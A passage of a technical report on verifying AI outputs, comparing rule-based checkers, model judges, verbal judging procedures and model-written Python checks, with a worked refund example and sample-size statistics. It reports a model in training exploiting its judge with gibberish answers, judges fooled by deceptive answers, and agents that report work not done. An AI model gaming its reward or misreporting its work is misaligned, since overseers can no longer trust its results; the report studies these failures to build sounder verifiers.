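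On its own, Qwen2.5-7B was no better than the rules, and the small reasoning model was much worse, apparently because it reasoned too much about easy cases. Both still improved on the rules when they reviewed only the answers the rules had rejected, because they accepted some correct ones. Fine-tuning raised recall, but the fine-tuned models also had the problem and the steps, so the table doesn't separate out the procedure's contribution.

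#### Rules and judges as rewards

Huang, Zeng and colleagues also used these verifiers to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR. With Math-Verify alone, the model's best average over six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0. When the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, before fine-tuning, reviewed the answers that Math-Verify rejected, the average reached 57.3. After fine-tuning, the judge was more accurate on the fixed test, but the model trained with it reached only 55.6 and later collapsed. After about 450 steps, the model was exploiting the judge with answers that were just a single "{" or a long run of gibberish. The model found these weaknesses unaided, whereas Egashira and colleagues had deliberately planted such weaknesses in their checkers.

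How much a model judge helps depends on the answers. Math-Verify recognized fewer than half of the right responses on the general science data. Adding general-verifier for training on that data raised the trained model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 41.4 to 45.0. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier matters most in training when the answers are hard to verify.

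Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested the judges for weaknesses with 13 kinds of deceptive wrong answer for each of 471 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 62% of the answers in the "answer explanation" category. Qwen2.5-14B, the model that carried out Wang and colleagues' verbal program, accepted 16.4% of the answers that contained HTML or Markdown formatting, but at most 2.3% in each of the other five categories listed in the main results. Nobody has published a test of the verbal program against these attacks, so it is unknown whether its extraction step would help.

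The most robust judge was xVerify-3B, a fine-tuned model that outputs its verdict directly and accepted at most 1.1% in those six categories. When it served as part of the reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that a judge that writes its reasoning first is easier to mislead, because a deceptive answer can steer the reasoning. If so, the steps a verbal program writes out provide a record of its checking but also make it easier to mislead. But writing first does not always make a judge easy to fool, since Qwen2.5-72B also did so and accepted at most 1.3%.

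### One prompt or a trained judge

A universal verbal program needs one set of instructions that works for every kind of question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this hard to achieve while building a benchmark for verifiers in *CompassVerifier*. They collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models and used several rounds of judging to find the difficult ones.

In the first round, three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave verdicts without reasoning, and Math-Verify also judged some mathematical datasets. The researchers dropped every response on which these judges agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest several times with different prompts, reasoning before each verdict. Many of its verdicts still differed between prompts. Some datasets needed their own prompts, such as a set of Chinese factual questions that needed instructions in Chinese. Human annotators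 labelled the cases that remained in dispute.

This process selects responses on which the judges disagreed, so it can't show how often prompts matter on ordinary responses. It also misses errors that all the judges share, because annotators never reviewed unanimous verdicts.

Liu and colleagues identified more than 30 recurring error patterns from the reasons the annotators recorded. For example, judges often accept any equivalent formula even when the question requires a simplified expression. When the gold answer lists several acceptable alternatives, a judge may require all of them, although one is enough.

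A verbal program could handle each pattern with a branch, but 30 branches would make it long and hard to maintain. Liu and colleagues instead trained a family of small models, also called CompassVerifier, on examples of these errors. They also trained the models on equivalent versions of complex formulas, and on reworded prompts to make the verdict depend less on the wording of the instructions. The disadvantage is that correcting a trained judge requires new examples and more training, whereas a developer can correct a written procedure by editing a sentence.

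### Python judges written by a model

A model can also write a code-based checker. An early example was PROVE, which Toh, Ghosal and Poria described in 2024. It translates each candidate solution to a mathematical problem into a Python program, runs the program, and discards the solution if the program's result differs from the solution's stated answer. It then chooses the final answer by a vote among the remaining solutions. PROVE needs a new program for every solution, so the computation it requires grows with the number of solutions.

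PAJAMA, which first appeared in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), reuses its programs. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) describe it most fully in *Codifying the Judge*. PAJAMA predicts which of two responses is better, so it measures preference rather than correctness. The June 2026 version of the paper excludes mathematics and coding prompts on the grounds that symbolic or execution-based verifiers suit them better.

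The researchers wrote ten rubrics that code can approximate, such as relevance, readability and logical coherence. Claude Opus 4.6 used them and ten labelled examples to write 80 Python functions for each dataset. Each function takes a question and a response and returns a score. The relevance rubric, for instance, includes a suggestion to count the words that the question and response share.

PAJAMA rescales each function's scores to run from 0 to 1, so that functions with different scales are comparable. If ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ are the rescaled scores of the two responses, the function votes according to

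d = ŝ₁ − ŝ₂.

Each function scores both responses, and d is the first score minus the second. The function votes for the first response if d is above a threshold τ, votes for the second if d is below −τ, and otherwise abstains. For example, if τ is 0.05 and the scores are 0.7 and 0.5, d is 0.2 and the function votes for the first response. PAJAMA uses labelled validation examples to set each threshold and to choose which functions to keep, usually between 8 and 21 of them. A statistical model then estimates each function's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, and weights its votes accordingly. If the combined probability is close to 50%, PAJAMA can pass the pair to a language model.

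The table compares the programs, without this fallback, with two model judges that received only a question about which response better served the user.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Programs | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8% | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| PandaLM | People | 70.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| MultiPref | People | 72.2% | 75.6% | 74.9% |
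| Preference-700K | People and models | 67.8% | 73.7% | 72.1% |
| All pairs | | 78.1% | 87.7% | 87.8% |

The model judges were more accurate than the code checkers on every dataset. Their lead was smallest on MultiPref, which has human labels, and largest on JudgeLM, where GPT-4 supplied the labels and a model judge may share GPT-4's preferences. It is unclear whether the judges explained their choices. The prompt in the June version permits only "A" or "B", while the one in the September version requests a justification, yet both versions report the same accuracy figures.

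The programs judged about 439 pairs per second, compared with 9 for Qwen2.5-14B on one graphics processor. Writing the 80 programs for Prometheus cost about $7, while labelling 20,000 pairs with GPT-4 cost an estimated $364. A reward model trained on the programs' labels scored 55.8% on RewardBench, compared with 52.2% for one trained on GPT-4's labels, but both scores are close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

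The fallback improved accuracy most clearly when the model was about as accurate as the programs. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, scored 75.0% alone. When it judged only the least certain third of the pairs, the combination reached 80.0%, higher than the model or the programs alone. With Qwen2.5-14B, sending 42% of the pairs to the model gave 84.8%, about three points less than having it judge every pair. With a strong judge, the programs save computation but lose some accuracy.

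The quality of the programs depends on the model that writes them and the instructions it receives. On Prometheus, programs by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.8%, while those by GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o scored about 82%. Without the rubrics, accuracy on JudgeLM fell from 81.1% to 66.6%.

### Searching for a small set of checks

PAJAMA combines many weak judgments about quality. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) instead searches for a few Python checks that together predict whether a response is correct. A model starts with labelled responses and writes up to three initial sets of checks. Usually, a response must pass every check in a set to be accepted. The system then repeatedly picks a promising set, has the model criticize it using examples of responses it wrongly accepted or rejected, and has the model write up to three revised sets.

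To decide which set to revise next, the system calculates

F1 + α √( ln(1 + T) / (1 + t) ) − β × (number of checks) + γ × (feasibility).

T is the total number of revisions so far and t is the number of times the system has revised this set, so the second term favours sets it has revised less often. The third term penalizes long sets. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the right responses and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set with the best F1. In the experiments, this set contained between one and six checks.

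The headline result is a 55.0-point gain in F1 on ComplexFuncBench, where a model has to call a series of software functions. GPT-5.4's first set of checks was extremely weak, with an F1 of 30.1, and its final set reached 85.1.

The published numbers fit an F1 averaged over right and wrong responses, not the F1 defined earlier in this report. If a share w of the responses is wrong, a verifier that rejects everything has an F1 of 2w/(1 + w) on the wrong responses and 0 on the right ones, so its average is w/(1 + w). On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 got 38 of 60 wrong, so rejecting everything would score 38.8. The first sets from three of the five models scored exactly 38.8. The second column of the table gives the better score of two trivial strategies, accepting everything or rejecting everything.

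| Benchmark | No checking | GPT-5.4, first set | GPT-5.4, final set | Gemini 3.1 Pro, first set | Gemini 3.1 Pro, final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 38.8 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 46.7 | 62.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.9 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 38.6 | 64.0 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 38.1 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 55.6 | 96.4 |
| IFBench | 39.5 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 29.4 | 81.5 |

The search clearly found useful checks, but these scores probably overstate how well the checks would work on new tasks. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured them on the same responses that guided the search, and reported the best of 27 settings of α, β and γ. They also tested the checks on another model's responses, but those responses were to the same tasks. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, Gemini's final set of checks held up well, at 79.5. On ComplexFuncBench, GPT-5.4's fell to 49.7. A checker that rejected everything would get the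 same score if only three of the 240 responses were correct, so the transfer results on that benchmark probably depend on very few correct responses.

The experiments compare the final checks with the first ones but include no model judge, so they can't show whether the code is more accurate than one. The checks also depend on a language model to extract the values they use. The best set of checks for AIME requires the final answer to match a field called `reference_answer`, but the extraction prompt, as printed, includes only the problem and the response, with no gold answer. If the model had no other source, it had to work out the answer itself, and the Python code then only compared two strings or numbers. A fair comparison would give a model judge the same labelled examples and extracted values, and test both methods on new tasks.

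### How code and models fail

These studies support some parts of the common view of code checkers and models better than others. In that view, code fails on wording its programmer did not foresee and repeats the error every time, while models fail on exact detail and vary between runs.

There is strong evidence that code checkers make errors on wording they were not written to handle. Such wording explains the code's errors on the telephone calls, many false rejections in mathematics, and the rules' failure on rephrasings in the 273-pair test. A check that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka print for ComplexFuncBench shows how easily this can happen. It expects a taxi search if the user's request contains "taxi", "cab" or "ride". Because "cabin" contains "cab", an agent asked for a flight in a particular cabin class would fail the check if a taxi search was available and it didn't run one.

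Code can also parse the wording correctly but measure the wrong thing. Huang, Qiu and Sala changed one of two equally good responses in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, and counted how often the verdict changed. They also had a coding agent, Claude Code, edit the programs to remove such biases.

| Change | PAJAMA | PAJAMA after edits | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the responses | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.1% | 40.0% |
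| Headings, bullet points and emojis | 23.1% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Fake references | 20.3% | 17.3% | 12.5% | 18.2% |
| Gendered phrasing | 7.7% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Padding | 9.3% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2.9% |

The order of the responses doesn't affect the programs because they score each response separately, which a model could also do. On the other four changes, the original programs were less stable than both models. For example, some gave bonuses for lists and headings.

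Code repeats its errors, and separate programs often share them. A PAJAMA program picked at random was right 62% of the time on average. If programs erred independently, a majority vote of 20 would be right about 86% of the time, but a vote of 20 random programs was right only 71% of the time. But a repeated error is easier to find and fix. Removing the formatting bonuses made verdicts more stable, although the decorated response then won 53% of the time, up from 49%.

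In the telephone calls, the models made errors about the order and completeness of recorded actions, which fits the claim that models fail on exact detail. In the main experiment, Meyer and colleagues audited 228 of the model verifier's verdicts, many of which they chose because they already suspected an error. They found 44 false rejections and only one false acceptance. The most common cause of the false rejections was faulty interruption markers in the call data, followed by wrong handling of numerical tolerances. A judge with explicit numerical requirements can therefore be too strict, whereas the yes-or-no prompt was lenient in the 273-pair test.

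The claim fits mathematics less well. Comparing mathematical answers often depends on exact detail, yet Qwen2.5-7B, given a bare question, had a precision of 99% on ordinary responses. The judges' more serious weakness was accepting nonsense or deceptive text, which the rules would usually reject because it doesn't match the gold answer.

These comparisons give the least support to the claim that verdicts vary between runs, because none reports how often a judge changed its verdict on an identical prompt. The "inconsistent" verdicts on the telephone calls contradicted the model's own evidence within a single run. The order effects in the table show that irrelevant changes to a prompt can alter a verdict, which is a different problem. The direct evidence still comes from Wang and colleagues' repeated runs, where verdicts varied with both prompts, though less with the verbal program. Code that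 depends on a model to extract its inputs, as in AutoPyVerifier, can also vary between runs.

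## Choosing, combining and testing a verifier

Code-based checkers and model judges tend to make different errors, so a verifier rarely has to rely on just one of them. Splitting "correct" into separate conditions and choosing a checker for each usually works better.

### Listing the conditions

For each condition, the builder should write down what would satisfy it and where to find the evidence, which may be in the response, a source document or the records of a system that the response changed. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system that generates office tasks for AI agents, links every requirement to a success condition, observable evidence, a code check or rubric item, and a weight.

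Some requirements are too vague or contradictory for any checker. In *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) describe a case from the car maker NIO in which they used Claude Opus 4.6 to check the code of an in-car WiFi system against written security requirements. First, a "rule miner" went through the requirements sentence by sentence, kept only binding statements that evidence could prove false, and listed the rest as problems. Words such as "strong" and "instantly" became rules only if they were tied to something measurable. A "code auditor" then checked the code against the resulting rules.

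The rule miner reported 75 problems in 222 items. One password policy required capitals, lower-case letters, digits and special characters, then gave an example that broke this rule. Nobody had noticed for more than a year. A checker given this policy would still return verdicts, but they would depend on whether it followed the rule or the example.

The audit produced eight findings of failure or uncertainty. Engineers inspected some of these and found no false alarms and one serious bug, which the developers fixed. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how many rules the miner missed. The miner's output varied between runs even at a temperature of 0, so they ran it up to three times and merged the results. Merging finds more rules but can't prove that the list is complete. Yin (2026) describes this limit for verifiers in general in *Grading the Graders*.

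Conditions also change once people look at real responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build checks for a model that extracted names from 100 tweets. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 proposes criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, as Python functions or judging prompts. The user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match the marks. At first, two participants rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

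A verbal program written before anyone has graded responses will contain first guesses at the criteria. Labels from early grading may follow a standard that the grader later dropped, so they need rechecking once the criteria settle.

Practical guides disagree about where to start. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, generally advise against this because nobody can predict how a model will fail. They recommend reviewing at least 100 records of real use and writing checks for the errors found. A builder can do both. A rule such as "no refund without an identity check" belongs on the verifier's list of conditions even if no agent has broken it, and the review adds conditions that nobody had thought of.

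### Assigning each condition to code or a model

A condition belongs in code if software can compute it from the text or from a system's records without interpreting the wording. This covers counts, sums, banned words and the order of recorded actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) also uses exact comparison for dates and identifiers. Conditions that depend on meaning, such as whether a reply blames the customer, belong in a verbal program.

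Practitioners in the EvalGen study similarly preferred code for checking formats, counts and specific phrases, and one chose a model whenever no Python function came to mind. They found code-based checks easier to trust than model-based ones, partly because they could read and edit the code.

Readable code can still implement the wrong condition. In one study, all nine participants wanted to exclude entities with hashtags. One meant that the model should not extract Nike from "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same Python check, which searched for "#" and was right only for the second. More grading could not fix this because every candidate check implemented the same wrong reading. The builder should try each code check on a case where two readings of the condition give different verdicts.

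Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that works without human input, on 100 product descriptions. SPADE looked for negative comments by searching for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen used a model. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, and SPADE's nine caught 49%. People had also chosen EvalGen's criteria, so the choice between code and a model explains only part of the gain. Each set of checks rejected 39% of the good descriptions, far too many for most uses.

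Many conditions need both kinds of checker. For example, to check whether a reply states the right refund, a model can find the stated amount and code can do the arithmetic. The verbal program should therefore tell the model to copy out the relevant words and leave counting and adding to code.

### When the checks disagree

Suppose code finds the right refund in the payment records, but the model finds the wrong amount in the agent's reply to the customer. Both results can be correct because they check different things, so the builder needs a rule for combining them. Anthropic lists three options: every check must pass, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or a mixture of the two. *Cowork-Gym* uses a mixture, with weighted scores and a cap on the total if the agent crosses a "red line".

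When a verifier judges correctness, the safest default is to require that every condition be met. If it only adds up weighted scores, a polite tone could make up for a wrong refund. Partial credit is more useful for tracking progress.

Two checkers are in real conflict when they reach different verdicts on the same condition. When code and a model disagreed about the telephone calls that Meyer and colleagues studied, each was right about half the time, so the choice of which to trust should depend on the evidence being checked. Code should normally decide about system records, and a model about wording that the code can't parse reliably. A person can settle the remaining conflicts, much as PAJAMA passes uncertain pairs to a model, and each settled conflict becomes a labelled example of an error.

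The model also needs a way to report that it can't reach a verdict. Anthropic recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. An "Unknown" should lead to a review and never count as a pass. In training, where nobody can review each case, the software can leave the response being judged out of the batch.

### A refund checked from start to finish

Suppose an online shop's AI agent handles a complaint about a teapot that arrived broken. The teapot cost $38.50 plus 8% tax, so the refund due is $41.58. The shop's policy forbids vouchers. The agent verifies the customer's identity, issues the refund and writes: "I'm sorry your teapot arrived broken. I've refunded $38.50 plus $3.08 in tax to your card and added a $10 voucher for the trouble."

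| Condition | Evidence | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent verified the customer's identity before opening the account | Tool log | Code | Pass |
| The agent made exactly one refund, of $41.58, on this order | Payment records | Code | Pass |
| The reply has at most 120 words | Reply | Code | Pass |
| The reply states the right refund | Reply | Model copies the sums, code adds them | Pass |
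| The reply offers nothing that the policy forbids | Reply and policy | Model | Fail |
| The reply does not blame the customer | Reply | Model | Pass |

The second check reads the payment records because an agent can report a refund that never went through. Only the first check requires actions in a particular order, because opening the account too early would itself be a violation. This is an exception to Anthropic's warning against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, which is based on the fact that agents often find valid approaches the designer did not expect.

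The software runs the first three checks and stops if one fails. Otherwise, it sends the model the policy, the reply and this verbal program:

```
Check a reply to a customer against the policy. Do the steps in order.

STEP 1. REFUND. Copy each sum that the reply describes as refunded, one
per line. Do not add them up. If there is none, write NONE.

STEP 2. OFFERS. Copy each phrase that offers the customer anything besides
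the refund. If there is none, write NONE and go to step 3. After each
phrase, write ALLOWED or FORBIDDEN according to the policy, or UNKNOWN if
the policy does not settle it.

STEP 3. BLAME. Copy each phrase that suggests the customer caused the
damage. If there is none, write NONE. A question about how the damage
happened is not blame.
```

For this reply, the model should write:

```
REFUND
$38.50
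$3.08
OFFERS
"a $10 voucher for the trouble" FORBIDDEN
BLAME
NONE
```

Code then checks that every copied phrase occurs in the reply, in case the model changed the text while copying it. The code adds the two sums, gets $41.58 and compares this with the amount due. The word FORBIDDEN makes the verdict "incorrect". A regular expression that collected every dollar amount would have included the voucher, giving a total of $51.58.

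No later step depends on the total, so the code can compute it after the model has finished. If the policy required an extra sentence for refunds above $50, the model would need the total earlier. The software would then split the program into two calls or give the model a calculator to use partway through.

#### What it costs

The table gives rough token counts for this case, assuming a policy of about 120 words. The yes-or-no prompt asks whether the agent handled the case correctly, so it must include the order and tool records. In the mixed checker, only code reads those records.

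| Part | Yes-or-no prompt | Mixed checker |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 20 | 150 |
| Policy and reply | 200 | 200 |
| Order and tool records | 200 | 0 |
| Total input | 420 | 350 |
| Output | 1 | 50 |

Both need one model call. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the mixed checker costs about 40% more. If the judge also writes 500 tokens of reasoning in both cases, the difference shrinks to about 6%. A current model might notice the voucher with either prompt, but the mixed checker also checks the refund exactly and records which condition failed.

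A universal program costs more because every call includes branches that most items never use. Wang and colleagues' published program has roughly 1,000 tokens of fixed text. Checking eight responses to each of their 44,851 training questions once would take 358,808 verdicts and use about 360 million input tokens for the fixed text alone. Their prompt also puts the answers before the steps, but many providers charge less when the opening text stays the same from call to call, so putting the fixed text first is cheaper.

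Generating new checks for every item uses far more tokens. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, the full system with GPT-4.1 used about 159,000 input tokens and 8,100 output tokens per item, while a plain judge used 990 and 7. That may be reasonable for a one-off request, but a shop that handles thousands of refunds is better off writing the code once.

### Building a test set

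A useful test set includes rephrasings and near misses made from correct responses. The verifier should accept the rephrasings, because they keep the meaning, and reject the near misses, because each breaks one condition. In the teapot example, a near miss might give the refund as $41.85 or promise a voucher "next time".

Testing the program above on rephrased replies soon reveals a fault. A reply that mentions "a refund of $41.58 ($38.50 plus $3.08 tax)" is correct, but the model would copy all three amounts and the code would add them to get $83.16. Step 1 needs another sentence: "If the reply gives a total, copy only the total."

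Testing a verifier on answers that are almost right reveals checks that never reject anything. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) gave models correct programs and had them add assertions, lines that stop a program if a stated condition is false. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's assertions scored 0.90 for valid syntax and 0.63 for holding on correct programs, but only 0.26 for rejecting versions with a deliberate fault. One useless assertion in the paper checks that a list's length is at least zero, which is always true.

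Faulty checks can badly distort benchmark scores. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one check rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after researchers fixed several such faults and gave it a less restrictive setup.

The set also needs ordinary responses in realistic proportions, and the builder should report results on these separately from results on the deliberately difficult cases.

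#### Keeping some items back

A verifier will look more accurate than it is if its author tests it on the items used to improve the prompt. *Validate Evaluator*, a skills.sh guide to calibrating model judges, sets aside 10–20% of the labelled items as possible examples for the prompt, 40–45% for development and 40–45% for a final test that the author runs once. All versions of the same question should go into the same part.

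The guide suggests labelling about 100 records, half of them failures. Its target is for the judge to accept more than 90% of the good records and reject more than 90% of the bad ones. About 22 of the bad records would be in the final test. If the judge rejects 20 of them, its measured rejection rate is 91%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 72% to 97%. A hundred records are enough to find faults in the judge's prompt but too few to establish that the judge meets the target.

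#### Reporting the errors

False acceptances and false rejections need separate figures because accuracy combines them. In the instruction-following study, GPT-4.1 judged 820 pieces of writing, of which 391 met their instructions. With a plain prompt, it made 347 false acceptances and 2 false rejections. With an optimized prompt that had it reason step by step, it made 41 false acceptances and 173 false rejections. Accuracy rose from 57% to 74%, but with the optimized prompt GPT-4.1 rejected 44% of the writing that met its instructions.

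These rates can also correct a pass rate measured in real use. If the verifier accepts a share q of all responses, and its true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates are t and f, the estimated share of right responses is

p = (q − f) / (t − f).

With t = 0.95, f = 0.10 and q = 0.78, the estimate is 0.80. The estimate is valid only if the rates measured in the test also hold for the new responses.

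The builder should run every item several times at the temperature planned for real use and report how consistent the results are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the average score and even increase the variation between items.

Someone also has to read some of the outputs, because a model can write a heading without doing the work under it. *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (2026), which tests a seven-step checking protocol, therefore separately records whether the output contains an expected section and whether the model ran the required check.

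### An experiment on ordered steps

The test on 273 pairs could not separate the effects of room to reason, stated criteria and ordered steps. Running the same judge on the same items with four prompts would separate them, if the first prompt had none of the three and each later prompt added one.

| Prompt | Reasoning before the verdict | Criteria | Ordered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | No | No | No |
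| Question with free reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Question with criteria in no order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the last two prompts tests whether the ordered steps help. The third prompt should contain every definition and rule in the procedure, such as "numbers in different notation can be equal", but no step numbers and no instruction to classify the answer first. Software can shuffle the rules for each item so that they have no fixed order. If the third prompt does as well as the full procedure, a list of criteria is enough, and it is easier to write.

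All four prompts should include the question and ask for a final verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". This removes the uncertainty about pass marks and about what the judge saw in the original test. The researchers should spend the same effort on wording each prompt and finalize all four before anyone looks at the test items.

The three prompts that allow reasoning should produce outputs of similar length, because otherwise extra computation could explain a gain. Setting the same upper limit doesn't ensure this, since a judge can stop early. Researchers can measure the typical output length of the full procedure on development items, ask for about that length in the other two prompts, and report the actual lengths. If the model has built-in reasoning, they should turn it off or set the same limit on it for all four prompts. If they leave it on, comparing the first two prompts no longer shows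 what reasoning adds.

A fifth prompt that gives the criteria but asks for a one-word verdict would help show how much the criteria help without reasoning, since the effects of the two overlap. At least one judge should be a current model.

### How many pairs the experiment needs

The number of pairs needed for a paired comparison depends on how often two prompts give different verdicts. Let P be the share of items on which they do, and d the difference in accuracy that the experiment should be able to detect. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference of that size), the number of pairs is

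n = ( 1.96 √P + 0.84 √(P − d²) )² / d².

Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*.

Suppose two prompts give different verdicts on 15% of items, and the smallest accuracy difference of interest is 5 points. At that difference, one prompt alone is right on 10% of items and the other alone on 5%. The two terms in the large brackets are 0.759 and 0.323, and the square of their sum is 1.171. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 469 pairs after rounding up.

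| Share of verdicts that differ | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 869 | 312 | 77 |
| 15% | 1,305 | 469 | 116 |
| 25% | 2,176 | 782 | 194 |

Which row of the table applies depends on the prompts being compared. In Wang and colleagues' test, the reconstructed error counts imply that the verbal program and the yes-or-no prompt gave different verdicts on 13% to 29% of the pairs. Two longer prompts with the same criteria would probably differ less often, and a small pilot can estimate how often. With 273 pairs and different verdicts on 15% of them, an experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 6.5 points.

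The figure of 469 is for one planned comparison of overall accuracy, such as the full procedure against the unordered criteria. Comparing each prompt with the next, three comparisons in all, takes about 625 pairs when the significance level is divided by three. To detect a 5-point difference in false acceptances, the set needs 469 wrong responses, because right responses can't be falsely accepted.

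Rephrasings of the same question are not independent, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single rephrasings when it estimates uncertainty. If each question supplies four pairs, and the differences between the two prompts have a correlation of 0.3 within a question, the required number of pairs rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, to about 890 pairs from roughly 220 questions.

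To test the result, the researchers count the items that only the first prompt got right and those that only the second did. With 469 pairs, the expected split is about 47 to 23. The usual method is McNemar's test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both prompts were equally accurate. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five versions of the test and recommends the "mid-p" version for general use. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in 9,595 scenarios, and it detected real differences more often than the traditional exact test.

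Running the judge several times on each item can reduce the number of items needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula that separates lasting differences between items from random variation between runs. Averaging several runs shrinks only the random part. For the 5-point example, the formula gives 463 pairs with one run each. If half the variance is random, five runs of each prompt reduce this to 278 pairs. The judge must then produce 1,390 verdicts per prompt instead of 463, which is worthwhile if human labels cost more than model calls.
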